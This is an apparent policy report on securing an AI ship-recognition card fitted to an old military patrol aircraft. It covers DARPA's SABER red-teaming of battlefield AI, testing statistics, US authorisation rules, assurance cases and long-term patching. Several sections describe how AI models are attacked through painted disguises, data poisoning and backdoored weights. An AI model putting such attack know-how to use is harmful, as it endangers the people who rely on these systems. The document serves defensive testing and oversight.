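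| Estimated dates | June 2026 to February 2027 | March to November 2027 |

The ground vehicle probably comes from RACER, another DARPA programme. A would-be bidder assumed so in a question published in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), and the agency's answer did not correct the assumption. According to Army Technology's *DARPA's uncrewed combat RACER completes first off-road test* (2023), RACER vehicles carry several lidars, pairs of stereo cameras, infrared cameras and radar, and collect four terabytes of data per hour. Attacking this combination of sensors is much harder than attacking a single camera pointed at a road sign.

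The red team may combine physical objects, calculated changes to images, ordinary intrusion and electronic warfare. Bastian, who manages the programme, identifies eight places where an attacker could interfere, from the scene a sensor records to the database of training images and the finished model. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

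In its call for proposals, DARPA promised the red team no passwords, hidden access or model weights before an attack. The FAQ, issued later the same month, says the exercises will compare four levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the model's inner workings, a gray-box attacker knows some of them, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. DARPA does not define the fourth level, hidden-box, but the bidder who asked about it called it "no box", which suggests an attacker who cannot query the model, as would usually be the case for a navy painting its own ships to fool it.

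The programme scores the red team with the formula

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three $\theta$ values add up to one and set the importance of each term; they are not model weights. DARPA wants $R$ to rise 10, 20 and then 40 percent above the first experiment's result.

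A higher score does not necessarily mean a more harmful attack. Suppose the three terms have equal weight and the first attack slows a vehicle from 20 miles per hour to 18, so that $P$ is 0.9, while $T$ and $C$ are both 0.5. If a later attack slows the vehicle to 6 miles per hour with $T$ and $C$ unchanged, $R$ rises by 46 percent. $R$ also rises by 46 percent if the vehicle still travels at 18 miles per hour but the team cuts both $T$ and $C$ to 0.2. Readers of SABER's results should therefore look for the speeds and mission failures behind the score.

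Three contracts are public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports two from February 2026, a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems and a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA had expected to start in November 2025.

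No results appear to be public as of early December 2026, although the red team would have completed three of the first four experiments if the estimated dates held. Much of the work is classified, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish, so the lack of published results is little evidence of how the attacks are going. Meanwhile, the vehicles are moving closer to use. In October 2026, four RACER vehicles at Fort Knox in Kentucky searched for and detected simulated enemies on their own, though a person had to approve any shot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. DARPA planned a further test with soldiers for December.

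SABER will not answer some of the questions about the patrol aircraft. The red team is allowed to break into a computer to alter a model's weights or its sensor data, but not to take over a vehicle's steering directly, so the exercises will not measure how easily an intruder could get from an AI card into an old mission computer. The programme also excludes generative AI, such as a mechanic's language-model assistant. It does not develop defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers.

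### Why nobody has shown these attacks in the field

Evasion attacks may not have been demonstrated in the field because they are too difficult to be worth an enemy's trouble. The attacker has to guess the model, the sensor and the weather, and then print or paint something that works from most angles. Smoke, nets and decoys are cheaper and also fool people. A state with good hackers may prefer to alter the software. If this is right, the air force could treat evasion as a minor risk and spend its money on securing the gateway and the maintenance laptops.

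The other explanation for why few successful attacks have been found is that hardly anyone has looked for them. In March 2025, Bastian reported that the Pentagon had no testing ground for AI red teams, no adequate tools or procedures for them, and no proper guidelines for certifying them. With these gaps, the Pentagon would find few successful attacks even if they were easy to carry out.

In at least one test, Australian scientists simulated attacks on the sensors, navigation and radio links of British and American robotic vehicles during a joint trial in South Australia in late 2023. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) quotes a Pentagon official who called it "rigorous red teaming". The trial weakens the claim that nobody has tested these systems, but the announcement did not include results.

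The evidence favours too little testing as the reason the demonstrations are missing. The attacks may still be unlikely to succeed, as the practical difficulties are real. SABER could help settle the matter by comparing attacks made with different levels of access to the model. If patterns work only when the red team has the weights, keeping the weights secret is a strong defence, and losing even one aircraft is a reason to retrain the model. If hidden-box attacks also work on moving vehicles with several sensors, secrecy will not be enough, and a navy could prepare its paint schemes in peacetime.

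### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose the air force shows the classifier 300 disguised ships that it recognises correctly without the disguise, and it gets every one right. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

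$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The air force can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. After $n$ trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is approximately $3/n$. If there were one failure, the air force would need 473 trials in total for the same assurance.

Three hundred frames from ten passes over one ship on a sunny afternoon are closer to ten independent trials than to 300. Ten successes in ten trials only show that the failure rate is below about 26 percent. Each trial should use a different combination of ship, disguise, distance and weather.

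The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test, and an enemy will look for others. If exactly one of 1,000 possible paint schemes always fooled the model, testers who chose a scheme at random for each of 300 trials would have a 74 percent chance of never trying the bad one. In that case, they would report a failure rate below 1 percent, which would be correct for ships painted at random. But a navy that found the bad scheme would use it on every ship, and the model would fail every time.

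For this reason, the air force should add a deliberate search to the random trials. Because it owns the weights, its red team can solve the pattern equation directly, as a white-box attacker would. The team can then paint the worst patterns on panels and photograph them from the air. If the search finds no pattern that works in simulation, that is some reassurance but not proof that none exists, because a better search might find one.

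### Testing every release

If the air force repeated all 300 trials for each of four updates a year, it would need 1,200 trials, or 60 flights at 20 independent trials per flight. An air force with 40 old aircraft also needs them for other work. Planning a single release per year would reduce the total to 15 flights.

Choosing conditions carefully could reduce the flying further. DOT&E considers live testing of every combat scenario "simply not feasible" and recommends design of experiments, a statistical method for getting the most information from few tests. Four disguises, three distances, three kinds of light, three sea states and two sides of the ship make 216 combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones include every pair of conditions at least once, for example each disguise at each distance. An enemy could still benefit from a combination of three conditions that the 12 leave out, so simulation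 has to cover the remaining combinations. DOT&E insists that testers keep checking simulations against physical results.

Replaying recorded images takes even less work. The contractor could run every disguise from past tests through a new model in minutes to check whether retraining has brought back an old weakness. But patterns calculated for the old model's weights are not the worst case for the new model, so the red team has to run its search again on each release.

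Most of these releases will arrive long after the air force has finished buying the card. The Defense Science Board (2024) urged the Pentagon to extend testing beyond a framework built around acquisition, but the Pentagon may lack the staff to do so. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that DOT&E's previous annual report had warned that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against AI and cyber threats. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the staff who remained after the 2025 cuts lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The skills shortage therefore predates the cuts, and restoring the lost posts would not be enough to fix it.

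A small air force would have even fewer specialists, so it should spend their time where a change has created new risk. For a release that contains only new weights, the patrol aircraft's testers could replay the old disguises, run a fresh search for bad patterns and fly the 12 chosen combinations. If the release also had a new driver or library, they would have to try again to break into the card. The full regression test on the rig could wait until someone changes the gateway, the mission computer or the card, as long as the gateway still limits what the card can send. If a painted panel fooled the new model in flight, the air force would have to either delay the release, which makes sense only if the model already on board resists the same panel, or warn crews which labels to distrust.

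## Getting the change authorised

After testing, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the American military this decision is called an authorisation to operate, and no system may begin operating without one. This section assumes that the air force with the 40 patrol aircraft follows the American procedure, because the United States publishes more of its rules than most countries do.

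### How an authorisation works

An authorising official, usually a senior officer or civilian executive, makes the decision and accepts the risk on behalf of the service. The Pentagon's Risk Management Framework leads up to it in seven steps:

1. Prepare. The program office names the people responsible and draws the authorisation boundary, a line around the equipment that the decision will cover.
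2. Categorise. Staff rate the harm if someone stole, altered or blocked the system's information. Altered ship labels are worse than missing ones, because a crew without labels can still identify ships by eye.
3. Select. They choose protections, called controls, from a standard catalogue.
4. Implement. Engineers put the controls in place.
5. Assess. An assessor checks whether the controls work and writes down what does not.
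6. Authorise. The official reads the file and then approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses.
7. Monitor. Staff watch for changes and review the controls at least once a year.

If the program office for an old aircraft draws the authorisation boundary around the card alone, the mission computer's weaknesses will be documented in a separate file, which a different official may review. DoD requires a written agreement whenever an AI system exchanges data with a system outside its boundary, but that agreement is no substitute for examining both machines. Drawing the boundary around the whole aircraft makes the review longer, but it is the better choice here because the worst dangers come from the connection between the card and the old computer.

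### The Pentagon's guide for AI

The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* adapts this procedure to machine learning. The Pentagon's chief information officer issued the second version in July 2025. DoD splits an AI system into the model and an infrastructure layer, which is the hardware and software that run the model. Only the infrastructure layer needs an authorisation to operate. The model goes through a shorter procedure called Assess Only.

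Assessors collect a model's bill of materials, details of its origin and training, and the results of scans and tests. This evidence goes into the authorisation file of whatever system runs the model. If engineers later repair the infrastructure, someone has to test the model again.

Weapon systems with AI must go through the full framework. The Pentagon classes them as control systems, computers that operate physical equipment, and refers their owners to its security requirements for such systems. On the patrol aircraft, the card would therefore have to go through the full framework, while the classifier would go through Assess Only. A program office in a hurry might call the card an "edge device", a small computer that processes data close to the sensor, because some edge devices can also use Assess Only under the guide. The official should refuse that label for anything that transmits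 on an aircraft's data bus.

Much of this is advice. Each military organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, and DoD concedes that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough. Two officials could therefore follow the rules and still reach opposite decisions from the same card.

### New models without a new decision

Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation, provided the cybersecurity team has checked that it brings no unacceptable risk. The authorising official can still demand a new decision, and DoD advises one if the risk has changed.

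The main argument for this is that it saves time. If each of the 35 releases expected over 25 years needed a new authorisation that took six months, the reviews would take up 17 and a half of those years, and a fix for a disguise already in use would arrive half a year late. The assessors would also have to reread the same documents about the gateway and the mission computer each time, even though new model weights change neither.

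But small changes add up. Suppose the first release only puts labels on the crew's display. A few years later the squadron uses the labels to decide which ships to photograph, and a later release adds an output that points the radar at suspected warships. No single step looks like a new system, and by then the official who accepted the original risk has probably changed jobs. The guide's safeguard works only if somebody notices that the risk has changed and tells the official.

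The first official can reduce this problem by listing in the original authorisation which changes require a new decision. For the patrol aircraft, these should include any change to the gateway, any new connection to the card, and any new use of the labels by the crew or the mission computer. New model weights that pass their tests would not need a new decision. The first installation would, because it adds a processor, drivers and a link to the data bus as well as a model.

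### AI that was already in service

The guide's exemption for AI systems already in operation spares specialists from a huge backlog. It also means that nobody has to produce evidence that no longer exists. A contractor that trained a model in 2019, for example, may have deleted the images and lost the staff who labelled them.

But under the exemption, the systems with the worst documentation get the least scrutiny, and military equipment stays in service for a long time. Applying the guide at annual reviews helps somewhat, because a reviewer who finds no record of a model's training data could at least recommend retraining it on data with a known history.

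The patrol aircraft had no AI until the card arrived, so the case for exempting it is weak. A program office could still argue that the aircraft is exempt because it has been operational since the 1980s. An official could settle this in one sentence of the authorisation.

### Flaws that stay open

If a scan finds a serious flaw that nobody can repair before deployment, the official can refuse the system or use a plan of action and milestones to justify deploying it. This document lists each open flaw, who must fix it and by when. Officials can even accept an AI system that nobody monitors, if they record their reasons in the plan and obtain an exception to policy.

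Legacy systems need some provision like this. The devices on a 1980s data bus cannot authenticate messages, and an official who insisted on fixing that would ground the fleet over a weakness it has had for 40 years. A written record also lets the next official see what the last one accepted.

Owners may list problems in the plan and then leave them unfixed. In GAO's 2018 review, one program office had fixed only 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities. The guide is not quite consistent on this point. DoD expects owners to track unmitigated risks until they close them, but it also allows for risks that "cannot be remediated", which no milestone will ever close. For such a flaw, the entry should identify the protection used in place of a repair (the gateway, on the patrol aircraft) and who must confirm each year that it still works.

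A long plan can also omit the most important risk. Scanners will list an outdated driver but not a backdoor in the model's weights. Testers can search for backdoors, but finding none proves little. Unless they write that uncertainty into the file themselves, an official might read about a dozen driver bugs and not learn of it.

### What Congress ordered

Congress asked for firmer rules in its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must deal with model files that run code, tampering, stolen models, supply chain attacks and several attacks that work on language models. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Pentagon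 also had to review how well its current practices work and report to the armed services committees of both houses by 31 August 2026.

Neither document appears to be public as of early December 2026. In August, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as due in three weeks. On the day it was due, the Pentagon approved a software instruction whose references include the July 2025 guide but no policy under section 1512. This suggests that the policy was late, or that officials thought the existing guide was enough. It isn't proof, because the law does not require the Pentagon to publish either document, and the two committees may already have the report.

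Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that contractors develop, store or host for the Pentagon, and a change to the purchasing rules to make them follow it. The definition in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers source code, training data and model weights, so it would include the patrol aircraft's 5,000 images as well as the finished classifier. The risks listed in the section include data poisoning, counterfeit parts and disloyal insiders. The requirements must be proportionate, and the Pentagon has to weigh them against the disadvantages of slowing AI down. The strictest requirements are for highly capable systems, so they would not apply to a ship classifier.

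Congress set a deadline for a progress update on this framework, also 16 June, but not for the framework itself. It told the Pentagon to build on existing schemes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive information. The Washington Examiner reported that on 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that scheme, planned for 10 November, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies. The new framework may therefore have to extend a scheme that is about to change.

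Neither section mentions the risk that an AI component poses to an aircraft's decades-old host system, or evasion attacks such as repainting a ship, although both lists of threats are open-ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes other parts of the act that have a more direct effect. One bans AI from DeepSeek and from countries including China and Russia unless the Pentagon grants a waiver, which limits the contractor's choice of base model. Another sets mandatory timelines for authorising officials, but only for cloud software, so it would not speed up a decision about the card.

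### Orders to move faster

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a successor to the Risk Management Framework. It has five phases (design, build, test, onboarding and operations) and replaces much of the periodic paperwork with automated checks and constant monitoring. Assess Only, the shorter route for models, remains in place, since the software instruction of August 2026 still refers to it.

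Constant monitoring suits a server that reports its condition every few seconds, but the patrol aircraft has no network connection. If technicians collect the card's logs once a month, an official could be looking at information four weeks old. The contractor's training computers and the squadron's transfer station could meet the new standard much more easily. The aircraft will probably need scheduled reviews for as long as it flies.

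President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI, on 5 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a move from the Biden administration's caution to rapid adoption. Security is still one of the memorandum's four policies. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements.

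For the patrol aircraft, such a clause would rule out a software licence that stops the classifier when a payment is late. It would also be a reason to change how releases are signed. If the card accepts any file with the contractor's signature, the contractor can alter the model without the air force's approval. The card could require a second signature, which the air force would add only after its own tests.

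The White House also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit a baseline of AI security practices and standard test methods for review. The methods must cover both the first approval of high-security AI systems and their upkeep. They could give authorising officials the common standard that the 2025 guide lacks, but some may remain classified, and the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate".

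According to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has created a team that can waive requirements that slow AI adoption, unless a law imposes them. The team could presumably waive parts of the tailoring guide, which is only guidance, but it could not waive sections 1512 and 1513, which are law. This makes the missing policy more important, because rules backed by statute are harder to drop when a program falls behind schedule.

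There are serious reasons to authorise the change quickly. A classifier that helps crews find warships is of no use until it is installed, and crews without it also make mistakes. Reviewers who demand perfect evidence will tend to approve equipment after it is obsolete. But the card will be in service for 25 years, and if the review is waived, a weakness it would have found in a month could remain on the aircraft for that whole time.

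### Code that an AI system wrote

The Department of War's August instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September. It encourages developers to use AI and holds them fully accountable for the result. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it about as rigorously as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects security or safety. Developers may not put non-public military code or documents into an AI service unless the service runs on the department's own systems and the department has approved it.

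An AI agent could, for example, write the program for the patrol aircraft's gateway in minutes, and an engineer could read every line because the program only has to check a 16-bit label and pass it on. But if the agent also wrote the tests and had misunderstood which labels are valid, the program and the tests could contain the same mistake, and the faulty program would pass. The instruction's requirement that people also review automated tests is therefore useful.

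A broader rule could cause more difficulty. All software on the department's systems must come with machine-readable evidence of its parts, how it was built and its security. The contractor could supply this for the card, but nobody could supply it for a 1980s mission computer whose source code is missing, so the program office would have to ask for an exception. The rule exempts software that the Pentagon pays for as research or as a prototype until it enters acquisition or operational use. A card that began as an experiment on one aircraft might reach that point without the necessary records. The contractor should keep these records from the first day of the trial, when doing so takes little effort.

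### The stalled plan for reporting AI incidents

Authorising officials would make better decisions if they knew what had gone wrong with similar systems. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would create a Pentagon program to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to operation, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. If another fleet found a driver flaw or a paint scheme that fooled its cameras, the patrol squadron might hear of it before an enemy exploited it. A central list of unfixed weaknesses would also be valuable to a spy, so the program would need strict limits on access.

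The House passed the bill on 22 July 2026, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that twelve senators were seeking changes to unrelated provisions in early December. If the two houses don't agree before the new Congress meets in January, the bill lapses.

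NSPM-11 does not fill the gap. Its public text defines "AI incident response" and then gives no order that uses the term.

### One argument instead of several files

An authorisation to operate covers cybersecurity. Other reviewers decide whether the aircraft is safe and whether the classifier performs well. DoD states that authorising officials are "not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decision. If an enemy uses paint to make the classifier mislabel an object, the problem is partly the responsibility of each group, but possibly none of them will take responsibility for it.

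In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe this problem and propose a remedy. They work for the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. In their example, security testers check a robot's software for the usual weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that the robot's machinery is reliable. Neither group asks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously, so it passes both reviews.

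Their remedy is an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim to the evidence for it. The top claim is always that the system, used within a defined scope, will do its job throughout its life without unacceptable risk. Developers divide this into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. The work has three phases:

1. Prepare. The developers describe the system and its limits, write the claims, and agree on what evidence each one needs and who will judge it.
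2. Establish. They test the system, fix what fails and test again, until the people responsible accept the top claim.
3. Maintain. They monitor the system and reopen the argument at set intervals, after major changes and when a new risk appears.

Existing safety and security documents can serve as evidence, so a program need not repeat every test. Kapusta and colleagues argue that this would save time, because developers now rerun tests and rewrite reports for separate offices. This is plausible, but they do not report any program that has tried it. They also leave each program to decide how much risk is acceptable, and acknowledge that their framework needs more detail before anyone can apply it.

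Britain's rules are closer to this idea. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers ethics, law, safety and reliability as well as security. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for their use of AI. The American guide splits responsibility between an official who accepts the cyber risk and others who answer for performance. The British arrangement makes it easier to identify the person who should have asked about the painted ship. The American guide is more specific about which evidence goes into which file, so a small program office may find it more useful.

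Such arguments can also fail. Britain's Ministry of Defence has long required safety cases for its equipment. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft that entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. Many of the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. A structured argument written to justify a decision already made can be worse than a checklist, because it looks more convincing.

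### An argument for the patrol aircraft

Here the top claim could be that the classifier, used only for advice, helps crews identify ships in camera images without unacceptable risk to the aircraft or its mission over 25 years. The table divides this claim into six smaller ones. The last column lists what would prove each one wrong, which gives limited protection against repeating the Nimrod mistake.

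| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The card can send the mission computer nothing except valid labels | Tests of all 65,536 possible labels; an attack by a team that starts with full control of the card | A laptop that technicians connect to both computers |
| The old equipment works as it did before | Bus recordings with and without the card; heat and power measurements | An aircraft whose wiring differs from the test rig's |
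| The aircraft carries the model that the testers approved | Hashes, signatures and the card's own logs | A stolen signing key |
| The model has no harmful hidden behaviour | Independent relabelling of the images; a trigger search; a second classifier on the ground | Correctly labelled images with faint changes |
| Disguised ships seldom fool the model | Varied flight trials; a search for bad patterns using the model's weights | A disguise that the search did not find |
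| A wrong label rarely leads to a wrong decision | Simulator trials in which crews receive false labels | Crews with no time to look at the image |

A cybersecurity review alone would concentrate on the first and third claims and could approve the card without examining the last. But the claims depend on one another. If simulator trials found that crews catch most false labels, the air force could tolerate some doubt about disguises and backdoors. If crews accepted nearly every label, it would need much stronger evidence on both, which may be impossible to get.

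The claim about hidden behaviour is the weakest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the reviewers are 70 percent confident in it and 95 percent confident in each of the other five, and that the claims are independent. Their confidence that all six are true is

$$0.95^5 \times 0.70 \approx 0.54$$

Raising the weak claim to 90 percent would bring the total to about 70 percent, compared with about 67 percent from raising the other five claims to 99 percent. Nobody can measure such confidence precisely, but the comparison suggests spending the next month on the training images rather than on a fourth test of the gateway.

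Reviewers can use the same table to see what to check again after a change. For example, if the labels are used for a new purpose, reviewers need to check the last claim again even if no files have changed.

The authorising official would still sign the American form, with the argument attached to the file. For the patrol aircraft, the official could reasonably approve the change on condition that the labels remain advice and never reach the weapons. If the simulator trials showed crews accepting nine out of ten false labels, the official should withhold approval until the display or the training changed, however well the card did in its cyber tests.

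## Keeping the system secure over decades of service

An authorising official approves the patrol aircraft's classifier on evidence from its first year, but the aircraft will carry it for 25 years. In that time, navies will launch new ships, cameras will wear out, researchers will find flaws in the card's software, and the card's maker will stop supporting it. The air force has to notice each of these changes even though the aircraft cannot report its condition over a network.

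### Finding out why accuracy has fallen

Drift is the growing mismatch between a fixed model and a changing world. The classifier would drift if the squadron moved to a region with unfamiliar fishing boats, or if navies fitted a new kind of mast. A worn camera or an attack can lower accuracy just as much, and whatever the cause, the crew would notice only that more labels were wrong.

The card cannot measure its own accuracy because nothing on board knows the right answers. Its scores are little help, since a model can give a wrong label a high score. People therefore have to check a sample. Suppose analysts on the ground label 200 randomly chosen images from the fleet each month, and investigate if the model got 17 or more wrong. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of an investigation is

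$$P(X \ge 17) = \sum_{k=17}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{200-k}$$

At a normal error rate of 5 percent, the check has about a 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm each month, or one false alarm every three and a half years. If the error rate doubles, the check has a 79 percent chance of catching the change in the first month.

A random sample gives little evidence of how well the model labels rare ships. If 1 percent of the ships are warships, 200 images will include about two, and the model could mislabel both without setting off the alarm. The analysts should therefore add images of ships that other sources, such as port records, identify as warships.

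When the number of errors rises, the pattern of errors and a few comparisons can narrow down the cause.

| Cause | Where the errors appear | Comparison that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | All aircraft in one region or season | The model still labels older images correctly |
| Worn camera | One aircraft, all kinds of ship | The errors follow the camera to another aircraft |
| Faulty card or altered weights | One aircraft | The same release labels the images correctly on a ground computer |
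| Bad or poisoned release | All aircraft, starting with an update | The previous release labels the same images correctly |
| Disguised ships | One navy's ships, often with high scores | The model recognises the same class without the new markings |

The cause will not always be clear from the table. A navy that repaints its fleet for ordinary reasons produces the same pattern as one that wants to fool the model. The air force can warn its crews without knowing the navy's reason. A backdoor produces no pattern until someone uses the trigger.

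These comparisons depend on good logs. For each label, the card should record the time, the class, the score, the hash of the model release, and the camera's exposure and temperature. It should also record restarts, corrected memory errors and failed logins. An intruder who controls the card could rewrite its log, so the gateway should keep its own count of the labels it receives and rejects. A button that lets the crew mark wrong labels would give the analysts some correct answers with almost no extra work.

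At 64 bytes per label and ten labels per second, a ten-hour flight would produce a 23-megabyte log, which is easy to store. Keeping the log secret is harder, because it shows where the aircraft flew and which ships it failed to recognise. The card could encrypt each entry with a public key while the private key stays on the ground, so that someone who stole the card could not read its old entries. A collection of logs may also be more sensitive than any single one. DoD recommends that, at least at every reauthorisation, owners review the information an AI system produces and decide whether it needs stronger protection.

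### The surge in recorded flaws

Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded software flaws for the year by 13 November 2026. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck judges that most of the surge comes from people searching code with AI. However, VulnCheck found only 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026), though discoverers may not always mention their tools.

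Attackers use few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4 percent and says it has been stable, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). NDTV gives about three in 1,000, based on attacks that CISA has confirmed. Both figures omit attacks that nobody has noticed or reported, which could easily include attacks on military equipment.

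VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that, among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to first known use fell to 80 days, from 120 days in 2025. A third of the exploited flaws were in content management systems, the programs that run many websites. A patrol aircraft does not need these programs.

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, warned on 10 September 2026 that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, "to our potential peril". DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) reports him saying that operators could no longer defer patches, partly because AI helps attackers chain together flaws that look minor on their own. Stanton contrasted networks with tanks, ships and aircraft, whose readiness he said the military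 understands. GAO's 2018 findings showed that the military understood the software inside weapons less well than this comparison implies.

Patches can also cause failures. In November the U.S. Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the NSA's internal network, according to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026).

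The approval process for weapons can also delay patches. UA.News reported that the Coast Guard took 15 years to certify a gun system. A patch would not necessarily take that long, but one that reopened such a certification would arrive far too late. Designers therefore have good reason to keep software that needs frequent fixes out of the certified part of a weapon, as the gateway does on the patrol aircraft.

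### Choosing which flaws to fix

A severity score describes a flaw in general, not its effect on a particular aircraft. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that security teams also need to know whether attackers are using the flaw, whether their own equipment is exposed, and how much harm a successful attack would do.

In June, CISA (2026) ordered agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer lower-risk ones. The order covers only civilian agencies, as *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes, but a military owner could use the same method. FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, lists the four tests in the first column below. The second column adapts them to the patrol aircraft.

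| Test | Question for the patrol aircraft |
|---|---|
| Public exposure | Can an outsider's data reach the flawed code through the camera, a release file or the maintenance port? |
| Known exploitation | Has anyone used the flaw against similar laptops, drivers or libraries? |
| Automatability | Could one infected laptop or release exploit it on many aircraft? |
| Technical impact | Would it give an attacker control of the card, and would the gateway contain the damage? |

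Whether a flaw is known to have been exploited should count for less on a military system than on an office network. A state with a working attack on a military card would probably save it for a war, so the absence of reported attacks is little evidence that the card is safe.

Suppose that 300 of a year's new flaws affect software in the card's bill of materials. If 220 are in functions that the card never runs, reviewers still have 80 to assess. Some of those may lack the details reviewers need. In April, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology stopped fully analysing older entries in its database of flaws and marked about 29,000 of them "Not Scheduled", according to NDTV. Reviewers are more likely to need those entries for frozen software than for new software.

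Because attackers can chain flaws together, as Stanton warns, the reviewer cannot simply rank the 80 flaws and fix the top few. Eighty flaws form 3,160 pairs, too many to test by hand. It is faster to start from each entry point and ask what an attacker could do next. For example, a flaw in the program that sends logs to the maintenance laptop might let an intruder run a harmless-looking program on the card, and a driver flaw might then give that program full control. Fixing either flaw breaks the chain, but the log program is probably the better one to fix because changing it does not require testing a new driver.

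The air force should issue an emergency release for a flaw that an attacker can reach and that the gateway would not contain. Other reachable flaws can wait for the annual release. The Pentagon has set roughly this pace for industrial equipment. Operators had 30 days to submit plans for closing security gaps and up to a year to bring existing systems into compliance, according to UA.News. Flaws that nobody can reach can stay unfixed, but a reviewer should recheck them each year in case a new cable or feature has exposed them.

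The maintenance laptops and transfer stations need fixes within days because they are ordinary computers and attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. IPinfo tracked websites after a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, was fixed in October. Within two days, 96 percent of the sites on selected networks where a hosting company installs updates had a fixed version, compared with 13 percent on cloud networks where each owner installs them. Although squadrons are not website owners, the difference is large enough to suggest that one office should update all the laptops.

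### When support ends

A flaw is harder to deal with when no company will repair it. In March 2026, Copeland stopped issuing fixes for the XWEB EVO, a supermarket refrigeration controller. Clubic reports that VulnCheck later published 14 flaws in the device and set up decoys. The first attempted attack came an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the American database. Owners could only isolate the device or replace it.

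The air force that owns the patrol aircraft will face the same choice. If the chipmaker supports each generation of processor for seven years, the air force will need to replace the cards three times in 25 years, in years 7, 14 and 21. That assumes each card enters service on the day its support begins. If testing and approval take two years, only five years of support remain, and the air force will need four replacements. If approval took 15 years, as it did for the Coast Guard's guns, support would end eight years before the card was approved.

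Support for drivers and libraries may end on different dates. A new library may require a new driver, which may not work with the old chip. The air force should therefore record the end-of-support date for each entry in the bill of materials and plan around the earliest one that matters.

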